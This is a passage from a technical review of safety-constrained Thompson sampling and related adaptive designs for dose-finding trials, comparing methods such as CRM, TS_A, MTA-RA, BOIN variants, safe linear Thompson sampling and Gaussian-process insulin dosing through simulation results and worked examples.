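The difference in total harm is smaller than it appears from these figures. In scenario 4, multiplying each dose's share of patients by its true toxicity gives 10.7 expected toxicities per trial under unrestricted sampling, 10.5 under the CRM, 10.2 under TS(ε) and 8.6 under TS_A. Unrestricted sampling gave the highest dose to more patients than the CRM did, but it also gave the lowest dose to more, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Across all nine scenarios, TS_A averaged 8.4 toxicities per trial and the CRM averaged 10.1.

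### The price of caution

TS_A avoided toxicities mainly by giving patients less of the drug. Averaged over the nine scenarios, 18 of the 36 patients got a dose below the MTD, compared with about 13 under the CRM. In scenario 3, where the highest dose was the right one, TS_A gave it to 11.6 patients and the CRM to 16.3. For people with advanced cancer, too weak a dose may also be a serious loss, but these simulations do not measure that loss.

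TS_A nevertheless recommended the right dose more often than the CRM in scenario 3. The CRM recommended the lowest dose in 9.6% of runs, although that dose had a toxicity of 1% and five higher doses were within the target. It probably stayed at that dose after a chance toxicity early in the trial. TS_A made the same mistake in only 2.5% of runs, so some random exploration helped.

Caution during the trial can also lead to a riskier recommendation afterwards. In scenario 2, TS_A recommended a dose above the MTD in 39.0% of runs, compared with 27.6% for the CRM. TS_A's rate was higher in seven of the eight scenarios where this mistake was possible, though sometimes only slightly. A method that seldom assigns high doses produces little evidence against them, so the final estimate depends more on the prior.

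In 1.1% of scenario 5 runs, TS_A recommended dose 6, which harms three patients in four. Fewer than 2% of runs could have given anyone that dose, so most of these recommendations probably came from trials that had never tested it. Restricting the final recommendation to tested doses would prevent this.

### Adding efficacy: TS_A against MTA-RA

For drugs whose efficacy levels off, the target is the minimal effective dose (MED), and the usual comparison is with MTA-RA, a design by Riviere, Yuan and colleagues (2016), in *Phase I/II dose-finding design for molecularly targeted agent*. It uses an admissible set with three conditions:

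- patients have already taken the dose, or it is the lowest dose they have not taken
- the probability that its toxicity exceeds the target is at most c₁
- if more than three patients have taken it, the probability that its efficacy exceeds a minimum ξ is at least c₂

MTA-RA then randomises only its estimate of the dose at which efficacy stops rising. It chooses among the doses whose posterior probability of being that point is within s₁ of the highest. Suppose the probability is 0.40 for dose 3, 0.30 for dose 4 and at most 0.10 for any other dose. With s₁ = 0.2, MTA-RA picks dose 3 with probability 4/7 and dose 4 with probability 3/7. It then estimates the efficacy of every dose as if that choice were correct, and assigns the lowest admissible dose with the greatest estimated efficacy. The randomness disappears as s₁ shrinks during the trial.

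For these trials, Aziz and colleagues gave TS_A the same three conditions, but it draws each dose according to that dose's probability of being the MED. They simulated 13 scenarios with six doses, 60 patients and a target toxicity of 0.35. They set ξ to 0.2, c₁ to 0.9 and c₂ to 0.4, and lowered s₁ steadily from 0.2 to 0. For five of the scenarios, the table shows how often each method recommended the right dose and how many patients got a dose whose toxicity was above the target.

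| Scenario | MTA-RA | Unrestricted | TS_A | Patients above target, MTA-RA | Patients above target, TS_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: efficacy levels off at dose 3, toxicity 0.15 | 54.9% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| 3: all doses work equally well, so dose 1 is best | 51.5% | 53.9% | 53.8% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 5: dose 4 works best but is too toxic; dose 3 has toxicity 0.25 | 25.9% | 40.0% | 30.6% | 23.4 | 6.4 |
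| 6: as scenario 5, but dose 3 has toxicity 0.35 | 24.6% | 22.4% | 14.2% | 18.1 | 2.8 |
| 13: efficacy levels off at dose 5, toxicity 0.30 | 50.3% | 39.0% | 37.5% | 6.5 | 2.8 |

TS_A did well when the right dose was comfortably within the toxicity limit and badly when the dose was close to the limit. It beat MTA-RA by 0.1 to 4.5 points in five of the six scenarios with a plateau at acceptable toxicity, but lost by 12.8 points in the sixth, scenario 13. MTA-RA also gave more patients the right dose during the trial. In scenario 13, about 18 of the 60 patients received the right dose under MTA-RA, compared with 11 under TS_A.

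Aziz and colleagues also tested whether the methods stopped trials when they should. When every dose had a toxicity of 0.50 or more, TS_A stopped 99.5% of trials early and MTA-RA stopped 90.1%. In another scenario, where the lower doses hardly worked and the higher ones were too toxic, TS_A stopped 94.1% of trials and unrestricted sampling stopped only 61.9%.

Stopping is sometimes the wrong decision. In scenario 9, the lowest dose had a toxicity of 0.25 and worked for 30% of patients, so it met both limits, while every other dose was too toxic. TS_A stopped in half of these trials and MTA-RA in 19%. Aziz and colleagues accept either stopping or recommending the lowest dose here, but stopping could mean abandoning a drug that helps some people. MTA-RA made a more dangerous mistake in a third of its trials, where it recommended the second dose, which had a toxicity of 0.43.

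In such scenarios, the reported patient shares add up only to the proportion of trials that ran to the end, so they seem to leave out everyone treated in a trial that stopped early. In scenario 9, the raw shares of patients given doses above the target are 49% for MTA-RA and 18% for TS_A. Among completed trials, the shares are 61% and 37%, which is still a large difference but a much smaller one in relative terms.

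### Thompson sampling with the BOIN interval rule

The Bayesian optimal interval (BOIN) design does not fit a curve. *A seamless dose-optimization design for monotherapy and combination therapy* (2026) describes how investigators compare the observed toxicity rate at the current dose with two boundaries. They raise the dose if the rate is at or below the lower boundary, reduce it if the rate is above the upper one, and otherwise keep the same dose.

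To set the boundaries, investigators specify the highest toxicity that would mean a dose is too weak, φ₁, and the lowest that would mean it is too toxic, φ₂. The boundaries minimise the chance of a wrong decision. The lower one is the observed rate that fits φ₁ and the target φ equally well:

λ = log((1 − φ₁)/(1 − φ)) / log(φ(1 − φ₁)/(φ₁(1 − φ)))

With φ = 0.30, the lower boundary is 0.236 for φ₁ = 0.18, and the upper boundary is 0.358 for φ₂ = 0.42. After three patients, the dose goes up if there were no toxicities, stays the same if there was one, and goes down if there were two or three.

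*Application of Multi-Armed Bandits to Model-assisted designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Kojima, 2022) adds Thompson sampling to this rule. The computer draws a toxicity probability for every dose tried so far, each from its own Beta posterior. If any draws fall between the boundaries, the next patients get the dose with the highest of those draws. If none do but some are below the lower boundary, the trial moves to one level above the highest dose tried. If all are above the upper boundary, it moves to one level below that dose. A second version redraws any value that is more than 0.05 from the observed toxicity rate. Both versions also use the 0.95 exclusion rule.

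Kojima simulated six scenarios 10,000 times each, with six doses, 36 patients in cohorts of three and a target of 0.30.

| MTD | MTD named: BOIN | With sampling | With redrawing | Patients above MTD: BOIN | With sampling | With redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose 6 | 48.9% | 17.4% | 53.8% | – | – | – |
| Dose 5 | 37.1% | 26.3% | 38.8% | 4.6 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Dose 4 | 46.8% | 37.1% | 49.6% | 4.7 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
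| Dose 3 | 50.9% | 46.7% | 50.5% | 7.6 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| Dose 2 | 54.7% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| Dose 1 | 76.5% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 11.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 |

Plain sampling never beat BOIN, largely because it raised the dose too slowly. If the first three patients have no toxicity, BOIN always moves up. With plain sampling, the draw for dose 1 falls below 0.236 66% of the time, so about one trial in three gives dose 1 again. Each later step brings a similar delay, which explains the very poor result when the MTD is dose 6.

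Redrawing fixed the delay but made the trial more aggressive. It identified the MTD more often than BOIN in the three scenarios with the highest MTDs, but it gave more patients too high a dose in every scenario where that was possible. Keeping draws close to the estimates does not by itself make a trial safe, because the estimates can be too low.

Randomness contributed little to the gains. A version that used the observed toxicity rates instead of random draws came within two percentage points of the redrawing version in every scenario. Kojima argues that the method suits real trials because investigators usually expect the MTD to be a middle or high dose. That expectation is reasonable for many drugs, but more patients receive overdoses when it is wrong.

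### Setting the thresholds

Designers should first work out how many patients would need to have toxicities for each threshold to exclude a dose, because a small change in the threshold can make a large difference for patients. With a target of 0.30, lowering the exclusion threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 means that a dose is dropped if two of the first three patients have toxicities, rather than only if all three do.

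| True toxicity of the dose | Dropped after three patients, threshold 0.95 | Dropped after three patients, threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3% | 22% |
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 34% | 78% |

The lower threshold drops four times as many doses that harm half the patients, but it also drops a dose that is exactly on target in more than a fifth of trials. The rule also depends on the target, and at a target of 0.20, two toxicities in three patients are enough to drop a dose even with the threshold at 0.95.

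The thresholds for Thompson sampling can't be translated as simply, so designers have to find them by simulation. Aziz and colleagues found similar results for TS_A with c₁ at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and worse results when c₁ was too small. *Enhancing Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials* (2024) likewise recommends choosing the feasibility bound in a calibration phase before the trial, and suggests a value below 0.5. For MTA-RA, Riviere and Jourdan's *Phase I/II Adaptive Dose-Finding Design for MTA* (2026) provides software with a trial simulator. The software's default thresholds for toxicity and efficacy are 0.90 and 0.40, the same values Aziz and colleagues used, but its default s₁ stays at 0.2 throughout the trial, so designers who want the randomness to fade have to change it.

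Extreme scenarios are more useful for checking these rules than an average over many scenarios, which can hide a bad setting. If the highest dose is right and few simulated patients get it, the limit on escalation is probably too strict. If every dose is too toxic and the trial often runs to the end, the exclusion rule is too loose. Frequent early stops when a good dose exists suggest that the rules for toxicity or efficacy remove doses too soon. In scenario 13, for example, dose 5 worked for 55% of patients at an acceptable toxicity, but TS_A stopped 17.3% of trials early, compared with 8.6% for unrestricted sampling.

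Designers can also use the computer's records to check how the restrictions are working. If the admissible set usually contains a single dose, or TS(ε) almost always accepts the CRM's choice, the trial is no longer exploring and the designers might as well use the simpler method. If TS(ε) often reaches its limit of 50 draws, the fallback rule is choosing many of the doses. If the final recommendation is often a dose that few or no patients have taken, the restrictions have protected the trial's patients by shifting risk to patients in the next trial.

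## What safety guarantees promise and what they assume

The thresholds in TS_A and similar methods come from simulations, so designers can rely on them only as far as the real drug resembles the simulated ones. Other methods come with a proof, usually that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no patient in the trial receives a dose whose expected harm exceeds a fixed limit.

That probability covers the whole trial. If each dose had a 5% chance of breaking the limit, and these chances were independent, 84% of 36-patient trials would give at least one patient an excessive dose. The algorithm therefore has to keep each dose's chance of breaking the limit far below 5%.

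The guarantee also applies to doses rather than to patients' outcomes. If 36 patients all take a dose with a toxicity probability equal to a limit of 0.30, about 11 of them will have a toxicity, and the guarantee will still have been met. For settings where doctors grade side effects, Dragazis and Pacchiano give a stricter guarantee about the harm each patient actually suffers.

### Safe linear Thompson sampling

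Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, published what they believe to be the first Thompson sampling algorithm to combine this kind of safety limit with a proven bound on regret. In their model, a treatment x is a list of amounts, such as the doses of two drugs given together. Its expected benefit is θ·x and its expected harm is μ·x, where θ and μ are the unknown benefit and harm per unit of each drug. The expected harm must not exceed a known limit C. For each new patient, the algorithm takes four steps:

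1. It estimates θ and μ from earlier patients' results, using a form of least squares.
2. It builds a confidence region around the estimate of μ, wide enough to contain the true value throughout the trial with high probability.
3. It keeps only the treatments whose expected harm is at most C for every μ in that region.
4. It draws a random θ near its estimate and gives the patient whichever remaining treatment has the greatest benefit under that draw.

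The random draw affects only the benefit. For harm, the algorithm always assumes the worst plausible value, so the test in step 3 is

μ̂·x + β‖x‖ ≤ C

Here μ̂ is the estimate of μ, and β depends on the confidence level. The term ‖x‖ measures the uncertainty about treatment x, which shrinks as more patients take similar treatments.

Suppose a trial tests one drug at doses from 0 to 1. The limit on the expected side-effect score is 2, and the true expected score at the full dose is 3, so doses up to 0.67 are safe. The designers know only that the expected score at the full dose is at most 5 and that the noise has a standard deviation of at most 1. If they accept a 1% chance of failure, the formula allows the first patient a dose of 0.28. If 20 patients take that dose and their average score equals the true expected score for it, the permitted dose rises to 0.30. After 200 such patients, it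 is 0.42.

A real trial would raise the dose as the limit rose, and so learn somewhat faster. Still, the assumption that the full-dose score is at most 5 would alone have justified a dose of 0.40 for the first patient. The general formula is so cautious that 200 patients' results add very little to what the designers assumed.

### Why the draws must be wider

Ordinary linear Thompson sampling works because its draws are optimistic often enough to keep the algorithm trying promising treatments. A draw is optimistic when the chosen treatment's benefit under that draw is at least as large as the best treatment's true benefit. A safety limit interferes with this optimism because the best treatment may not be permitted yet.

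Suppose the best safe dose is 60 mg, but the algorithm can so far permit only 30 mg. For 30 mg to look as good as 60 mg really is, the drawn benefit per milligram must be twice the true value. Moradipari and colleagues therefore widen the sampling noise by a factor of

1 + 2LS/C

where L is an upper bound on the size of a treatment and S is an upper bound on the size of θ and μ. In the one-drug example, with L = 1, S = 5 and C = 2, the noise becomes six times as wide.

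The algorithm adds the most noise for combinations that few patients have taken. It therefore tends to try the permitted combinations with the least data, and the results also narrow its estimate of harm, which expands the safe set. An earlier upper-confidence-bound (UCB) method needed a separate phase of pure exploration to achieve this. But the wider margin may matter as much as the randomness. When Moradipari and colleagues gave a simple UCB method the same wider margin, it beat their own algorithm on many simulated problems, though it did badly on others.

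With a single drug, the randomness hardly helps. If benefit is proportional to dose, any positive draw leads to the highest permitted dose and any negative draw leads to no drug. Wider noise then only makes it more likely that a patient gets no drug.

For T patients and d drugs, regret is at most of order

d^(3/2) × √(log d) × √T × (log T)^(3/2)

This bound grows at the same rate as the one for linear Thompson sampling without a safety limit, so the limit does not change how fast the average loss shrinks. But the bound also includes the factor 1 + 2LS/C, which becomes very large when the limit is strict. For 36 patients in the one-drug example, the bound on lost benefit is at least 3,900 units, whereas giving nobody the drug could lose at most 180.

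### Safe for every patient, or only in total

Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, offer three algorithms, and only one of them protects every patient. This algorithm, S-COLTS, starts from a treatment that doctors already know to be safe. It draws random values for harm as well as benefit and finds the best treatment under the draw. It then moves that treatment back towards the known safe one until it passes a worst-case test like the one above. The main term of its regret is

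(1 + Δ/Γ) × Õ(√(d³T))

Here Δ is the benefit lost by staying with the safe treatment, and Γ is the gap between that treatment's harm and the limit. Gangrade and Saligrama describe the factor in brackets as the "price" of always being safe. Suppose the toxicity limit is 0.30 and the best dose helps 40 more patients in 100 than the safe dose does. The factor is 3 if the safe dose has a toxicity probability of 0.10, and rises to 9 if that probability is 0.25.

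S-COLTS first has to measure Γ by giving the safe treatment repeatedly, unless the safe treatment is no drug at all. With a gap of 0.20 and δ = 0.05, the stopping rule would require about 4,700 patients. If adjusted for the smaller noise of yes-or-no outcomes, it would still require about 1,100.

The other two algorithms, E-COLTS and R-COLTS, need no safe starting treatment, but they bound only the total excess harm. Each patient's excess is the amount by which expected harm exceeds the limit, or zero if it does not, so mild doses cannot offset harsh ones. The total grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of patients, so the average excess shrinks over time, but early patients may receive doses with expected harm far above the limit.

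All three algorithms use the same random numbers to raise the drug's apparent benefit and lower its apparent harm. This makes the best treatment likely to look acceptable, but it also makes the drug look safest when it looks most effective. S-COLTS corrects for this with its worst-case test, which the other two lack. In 100 simulated runs of 50,000 rounds, neither S-COLTS nor the algorithm of Moradipari and colleagues broke a limit, although the settings allowed failure in 10% of runs. Without the test, the excess over the limit of 0.27 averaged roughly 0.07 per round.

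*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals with whole sequences of actions, which in medicine could be a course of treatment. Thompson sampling would draw one model of how the patient responds and act as if it were true. The paper's method draws many models and permits only plans whose expected total harm is below the limit by a margin in every one. If at least one of the models is close to the truth, the plan is also safe in reality. With high probability, this holds for every course of treatment, and so for every patient. But the limit applies to the expected total over the course, so a plan could still concentrate the harm in a single day.

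To be confident that one model is close enough, the method needs a number of models M of at least

M = log(δ) / log(1 − exp(−D(B²/2 + φ)))

D is the number of quantities that describe the patient's state, B limits how wrong the initial model can be, and φ grows as the standard for "close enough" becomes stricter. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, a model needs about 440 draws for one quantity and over 200 billion for five. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer draws were enough in practice, but the proof does not cover a system that uses fewer than it requires. They tested the method on simulated control tasks and a remote-controlled race car, not on patients. In two of the simulated tasks, a version that applied the limit only to the average model violated that limit.

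SEEDA, which Shen and colleagues built for dose-finding trials, is a UCB method rather than a form of Thompson sampling. It limits only average toxicity across the trial, and it gives every dose once at the start. After that, it chooses from an admissible set of doses. It models the probability of toxicity at each dose as pₖ = gₖᵃ, where gₖ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 for each dose and a larger a means a milder drug. To form the set, SEEDA adds a confidence margin to its estimate of a and keeps every dose that would be within the limit on the resulting milder curve. It therefore excludes a dose only once the data show that it is too toxic, whereas safe linear Thompson sampling requires evidence that a dose is safe before allowing it.

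The margin can be wide in a small trial. It is about 2.5 after 36 patients in a trial with six doses, δ = 0.05, the exponent that Shen and colleagues suggest and a model-dependent constant of 1. If the estimate of a is 1, a dose with an estimated toxicity of 0.70 would have a toxicity of only 0.28 on the milder curve. That is below a limit of 0.35, so patients could still get the dose. Shen and colleagues prove that the expected number of patients on excessively toxic doses stays below a fixed bound however long the trial runs, but with settings like these the bound can be in the thousands.

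SEEDA did better than that in simulated trials of up to 300 cohorts of three patients. In one scenario, efficacy levelled off at the third of six doses, and the top two doses exceeded the toxicity limit of 0.35. SEEDA gave those two doses to 17% of patients, while a version of independent Thompson sampling that chose doses for efficacy alone gave them to 46%. Yet average toxicity under Thompson sampling was 0.32, also within the limit.

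*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) describes a method that instead limits how often a patient's outcome falls more than a set tolerance below what standard care would have achieved. If the accepted rate is 5%, up to 15 of 300 patients can do this much worse, and all 15 could be among the first to enrol. In a trial of 36 patients, a rate of 1% permits no violations, because even one would exceed it.

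### What certainty costs without a model

Suppose the designers assume only that each dose has a fixed probability of toxicity. If n patients take a dose and none has a toxic reaction, the 95% upper confidence bound on that probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Patients in a row without toxicity | 95% upper bound on toxicity | Chance of such a run if the true toxicity is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 73% |
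| 6 | 0.39 | 53% |
| 8 | 0.31 | 43% |
| 9 | 0.28 | 39% |
| 14 | 0.19 | 23% |

The 3+3 rule raises the dose after three patients without toxicity, when the 95% upper bound on the true probability of toxicity is still 0.63. Bringing that bound below 0.30 takes nine patients in a row without toxicity, which would happen just 39% of the time even at a dose that harms only one patient in ten. If one patient has a toxicity, the trial needs 14 patients on that dose instead of nine. To be 95% certain about six doses at once, it needs 14 patients without toxicity on each, or 84 in all.

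The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) may never pass the safety test. If its probability of causing toxicity is exactly 0.30, nine patients in a row will avoid toxicity in only 4% of trials, and in those trials the bound will be wrong. A trial that requires this much evidence will usually settle on a dose below the MTD.

The proof also cannot protect the patients who supply it, because nine people must take the dose before anyone can call it safe. The upper bound for an untried dose is 1, so without a model, a rule that requires certainty in advance would never let the first patient try it.

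### What a model adds and what it risks

If nine patients take dose 3 without toxicity, designers who assume that toxicity rises with dose can also treat doses 1 and 2 as safe, but not dose 4. To treat a higher dose as safe before anyone takes it, they have to assume a limit on how steeply toxicity can rise.

The curve pₖ = gₖᵃ is one such assumption. Suppose g is 0.10 for the lowest dose and 0.20 for the next. If the second dose's toxicity is above 0.30, the curve implies that the first dose's is above 0.18. Sixteen patients in a row without toxicity on the first dose would rule out a rate above 0.18 with 95% confidence, so investigators could conclude that the second dose's toxicity is no higher than 0.30 before giving it to anyone.

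Now suppose the true toxicity rates are 0.02 at the first dose and 0.60 at the second, which no curve of this form can fit. In 72% of trials, sixteen patients in a row will avoid toxicity on the first dose, and the model will then clear the second dose, which harms 60% of patients. More data from the first dose make the error worse. If 2 of 100 patients on the first dose have a toxicity, the model estimates the second dose's toxicity rate at 0.065, with a narrow confidence interval.

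Most of the proofs described above assume that the model's form is correct, so they do not cover this case. The guarantee of Avery and colleagues does not depend on a correct dose–response model, but it limits only how often violations happen. Their algorithm becomes more cautious when too many patients have done worse, so it compensates for a wrong model only after some patients have been harmed. The linear model fails in the same way if harm at first rises in proportion to dose and then jumps, as it may have in Rennes. More flexible models lower this risk, but they need more data before they can clear a higher dose, and they still assume some limit on how abruptly toxicity can change. Cautious steps and a rule against skipping doses are still useful alongside a proof because they limit the harm when the model is wrong.

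### When the other assumptions fail

A guarantee that covers every patient requires a starting dose known to be safe. The linear models treat a dose of zero as harmless, but a seriously ill patient may well be harmed by going untreated, and giving no drug provides no data on its effects. Dragazis and Pacchiano therefore calculate a positive starting dose from assumed upper limits on the noise and on patients' expected side effects. If those limits are too low, the first patient may get an overdose before any data can reveal the mistake. With S-COLTS, an unsafe starting dose would keep causing harm, because the algorithm returns to it whenever uncertainty is too high.

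A dose that is safe for one patient may be unsafe for another, such as someone whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. Gangrade and Saligrama call it unrealistic to assume that one action is safe in every context. They suggest starting instead from a safe policy, a rule that gives a safe dose for each kind of patient. Using S-COLTS would then require knowing how far each of those doses is from the limit, which they leave as an open problem.

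The noise bound matters most when doctors record a graded score. If the noise is normal and its true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, a 95% upper bound on expected harm will fail about 21% of the time instead of 5%. Designers can protect patients by assuming more noise, but this lowers the permitted doses and slows every increase. Yes-or-no outcomes avoid the problem because a variable that can only be 0 or 1 has a known maximum spread.

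The proofs also assume that each result arrives before the algorithm chooses the next dose. Suppose 40% of patients on a dose will have a toxicity, but only half of these toxicities have appeared when the algorithm counts them. The chance of seeing nine patients in a row without toxicity rises from 1% to 13%, so the trial is much more likely to wrongly clear the dose. Waiting for complete results restores the guarantee, but if toxicities can take 28 days to appear, treating nine patients one at a time takes more than eight months. Insulin suits these methods better because its effect on blood glucose appears within hours.

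Finally, the patients in the trial may differ from those who supplied the earlier data. Avery and colleagues describe a method calibrated at Hospital A and then used at Hospital B, where patients are older. They correct for this by weighting each patient from A by their age group's share of patients at B, divided by its share at A. If 20% of patients at A and 60% at B are over 70, each older patient from A counts three times and each younger one counts half. This works only if patients of the same age respond in the same way at both hospitals. If Hospital A had no patients over 80, its data could not be weighted to estimate how such patients would respond.

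## Fitting the dose to the individual patient

A dose that is safe and effective on average can be too strong for one patient and too weak for another. To fit doses to individuals, the sampler needs a model that predicts a patient's response from characteristics (covariates) such as age, weight or kidney function. But each covariate divides the patients into smaller groups, and early trials already have few patients.

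### Few patients of each kind

The simplest approach is to run a separate Thompson sampler for each type of patient. Varatharajah and Berry (2022), in *A Contextual-Bandit-Based Approach for Informed Decision-Making in Clinical Trials*, tried this on records from the International Stroke Trial, which compared aspirin, heparin, both and neither in 19,435 patients. Their only covariate was whether the patient had atrial fibrillation, so they needed just two samplers. They report a 73% gain over random assignment in matching patients to the most suitable treatment, compared with 64% for methods that ignored the covariate. The two figures are hard to compare because the first comes from outcomes simulated with separate success rates for each type of patient, and the second from outcomes simulated with pooled rates.

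With D yes-or-no covariates, there are 2ᴰ types of patient. Six covariates make 64 types, so even a trial of 654 people would have only about ten of each type to divide among all the doses. Many types would be missing from a phase I trial of 36 patients.

A regression model needs less data because it assumes that each covariate shifts the response by a fixed amount, whatever the patient's other characteristics. With six covariates and six treatment groups, it has to estimate 7 × 6 = 42 coefficients for each outcome, while separate samplers would have to estimate 64 × 6 = 384 success rates. But if a drug is dangerous only for people who are both old and underweight, this assumption is false, and a model that adds separate effects of age and weight will underestimate their risk.

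### Two samplers joined by a weight

Kanrar and colleagues use such a model in risk-inclusive Thompson sampling, which is meant for phase II trials. One sampler learns how effective each dose is and another how safe it is. For a patient with covariates x, the computer draws a set of coefficients for every dose a from each sampler's posterior and calculates

score(a, x) = w × (b₀ₐ + bₐ·x) + (1 − w) × (g₀ₐ + gₐ·x)

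The b coefficients predict efficacy, the g coefficients predict safety, and the patient gets the dose with the highest score. The score is the weighted one from the discussion of dose definitions, but two patients who arrive on the same day can now have different best doses.

The weight w is hard to interpret unless both outcomes are on the same scale. If efficacy runs from 0 to 100 and safety from 0 to 10, safety has little effect on the sampler's choice of dose at a weight of 0.5. Kanrar and colleagues recommend dividing each outcome by the range in which most results should fall.

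They tested the method in 1,000 simulated trials, each with 200 participants assigned to a placebo or a low, medium or high dose. The first 24 participants were randomised equally, each result arrived after a delay of ten participants, and w was 0.5. Participants differed in one covariate, z, which had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For someone with z = 0, the high dose had an efficacy of 3.1 and a safety of 2.0, the same as the placebo. At z = 2 or z = −2, its efficacy fell to 1.5 and its safety to −0.4. On average, the high dose was the most effective, but the medium dose had the best score.

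Thompson sampling for efficacy alone lost the least efficacy, but it lost even more safety than equal randomisation did. A sampler that ignores side effects can therefore be less safe for patients than no adaptation, because it concentrates them on the strongest dose. The risk-inclusive version lost the least safety of the three methods but gave up some efficacy, and its loss on the combined score was similar to that of the efficacy-only sampler.

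These results depended on giving the model both z and z². In another test, Kanrar and colleagues gave it only z, and losses increased. The simulated harm was the same at z = 2 and z = −2, so the best-fitting straight line is flat. A model with only z would therefore treat everyone as average and give the high dose to the few people at the extremes as often as to anyone else.

### How much depends on the weight

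Kanrar and colleagues also used data from a phase IIb trial in alopecia areata, an autoimmune disease that causes hair loss. The 654 participants had taken a placebo or one of five doses. Efficacy was the change in scalp hair loss after 24 weeks, and safety was the change in lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The model used six covariates, including age, body mass index and initial hair loss.

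In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers drew 654 participants at random, with replacement, and let the algorithms assign the doses again. The first 60 participants were randomised equally. If an algorithm chose the dose that a participant had really taken, it received the real outcome. Otherwise, it received a prediction from a random forest, a machine-learning model fitted to the trial data. With six groups of similar size, about five outcomes in six would be predictions, so the method is closer to a simulation than to a test in patients.

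The table shows the average outcomes that Kanrar and colleagues report, on a standardised scale, and the scores they imply for three weights.

| Group | Efficacy | Safety | Score, w = 0.3 | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | −0.52 | 0.46 | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Dose 1 | −0.63 | 0.13 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| Dose 2 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
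| Dose 3 | 0.31 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Dose 4 | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Dose 5 | 0.44 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

With the weight w set to 0.5, the risk-inclusive sampler slightly favoured doses 3 and 4 over dose 5, while the efficacy-only sampler concentrated on dose 5. Kanrar and colleagues point out that dose 3 was the one approved for its favourable safety. But the sampler's agreement with that approval depends on w, because dose 3 has the highest average score only when w is between about 0.41 and 0.59. The highest score goes to dose 5 above that range and to the placebo below it. Kanrar and colleagues advise a lower weight in dermatology, but at w = 0.4 their sampler would have favoured the placebo.

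In a weighted score, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm, so the weight doesn't protect an individual patient from a dose that doctors would consider unsafe. The algorithm also keeps every dose's probability of being assigned above a minimum, such as 0.05, so it can assign a harmful dose even when that dose scores very poorly. To limit harm, designers would have to first remove the doses that are probably unsafe for that patient, then apply the score and the minimum only to the rest.

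Another weakness, which Kanrar and colleagues acknowledge, is that the two samplers treat efficacy and safety as unrelated. A patient who clears a drug slowly has more of it in the blood, which may increase both benefit and side effects. Drawing efficacy and safety separately can combine the benefit of high exposure with the side effects of low exposure. Kanrar and colleagues also warn that the method may not suit trials with fewer than about 200 participants.

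*Optimal dose selection in phase I/II dose finding trial with contextual bandits* (Wang and Tiwari, 2025) compares joint models of efficacy and safety in cancer trials with direct models of a single measure of clinical utility, and with samplers that use no model. Modelling utility directly is simpler, but a middling utility could mean either a mild dose that hardly works or an effective one that harms many people. Applying a toxicity limit requires telling the two apart.

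Wang and Tiwari combine Thompson sampling with the Bayesian bootstrap. Their method gives every past patient a random weight, refits the model to the weighted data and treats the result as a draw from the posterior. This works with models whose posterior has no convenient formula, but the draws can vary too little when there are very few patients. For example, if none of the first three patients on a dose has a toxicity, reweighting their results cannot produce one. Wang and Tiwari also examine how many times a trial should update its model and how to use weak prior information. Their case study tests trial designs in simulated patients and does not concern a particular drug or tumour type.

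### One patient, many doses

Insulin poses a different problem, because someone with type 1 diabetes may take it before every meal for life. The result of each dose informs the same patient's next one, so the patient who takes the risk of an exploratory dose also benefits from the information. But one bad dose can put the patient in hospital, and that risk recurs at every meal.

Demirel and colleagues fit a separate model to each patient. It predicts blood glucose 150 minutes after a meal from the insulin dose, the carbohydrate in the meal and the patient's glucose beforehand. They use a Gaussian process, which gives every combination of meal and dose a predicted glucose level and a measure of uncertainty, and assumes that similar combinations have similar results. A function called the kernel, k, specifies how similar they are. With a prior prediction of zero, the prediction for a new combination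 x after N meals is

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

Here y lists the glucose levels measured so far, k(x) contains the similarity of x to each earlier combination, K contains the similarities among those combinations, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise.

Suppose the model predicts a glucose level of 130 mg/dl after 6 units of insulin, with a standard deviation of 40, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10. The patient takes 6 units and the reading is 110. The prediction for 6 units drops by 19, and its standard deviation shrinks from 40 to 10. If the kernel sets the correlation between the predictions for 6 and 7 units at 0.9, the prediction for 7 units drops by 17 and its standard deviation shrinks to about 20. The prediction for 12 units, which has a correlation of 0.1 with the prediction for 6, remains almost as uncertain as before.

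Thompson sampling draws a random curve of glucose against dose from this model and chooses the dose where the curve is closest to the target of 112.5 mg/dl. Without restrictions, it could choose 12 units simply because the patient has never tried that dose.

### Starting from a dose calculator

The safe version starts from the dose that an ordinary bolus calculator recommends. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, give the standard formula:

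dose = carbohydrate / carbohydrate ratio + (current glucose − target) / correction factor − insulin still active

Suppose one unit of insulin covers 10 g of carbohydrate and lowers glucose by 37.5 mg/dl. A patient at 150 mg/dl who is about to eat 60 g then needs seven units: six for the meal and one to bring glucose down to the target of 112.5 mg/dl. Both ratios differ between patients. If one unit actually covers 15 g in this patient, five units would have been enough, and the extra two would push glucose 75 mg/dl below the target, to a life-threatening 37.5 mg/dl.

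The algorithm then adds doses near those it already considers safe. Let l and u be the lower and upper confidence bounds on glucose at a safe dose d, and let L be the most that glucose could change per unit of insulin. A new dose d′ joins the set if

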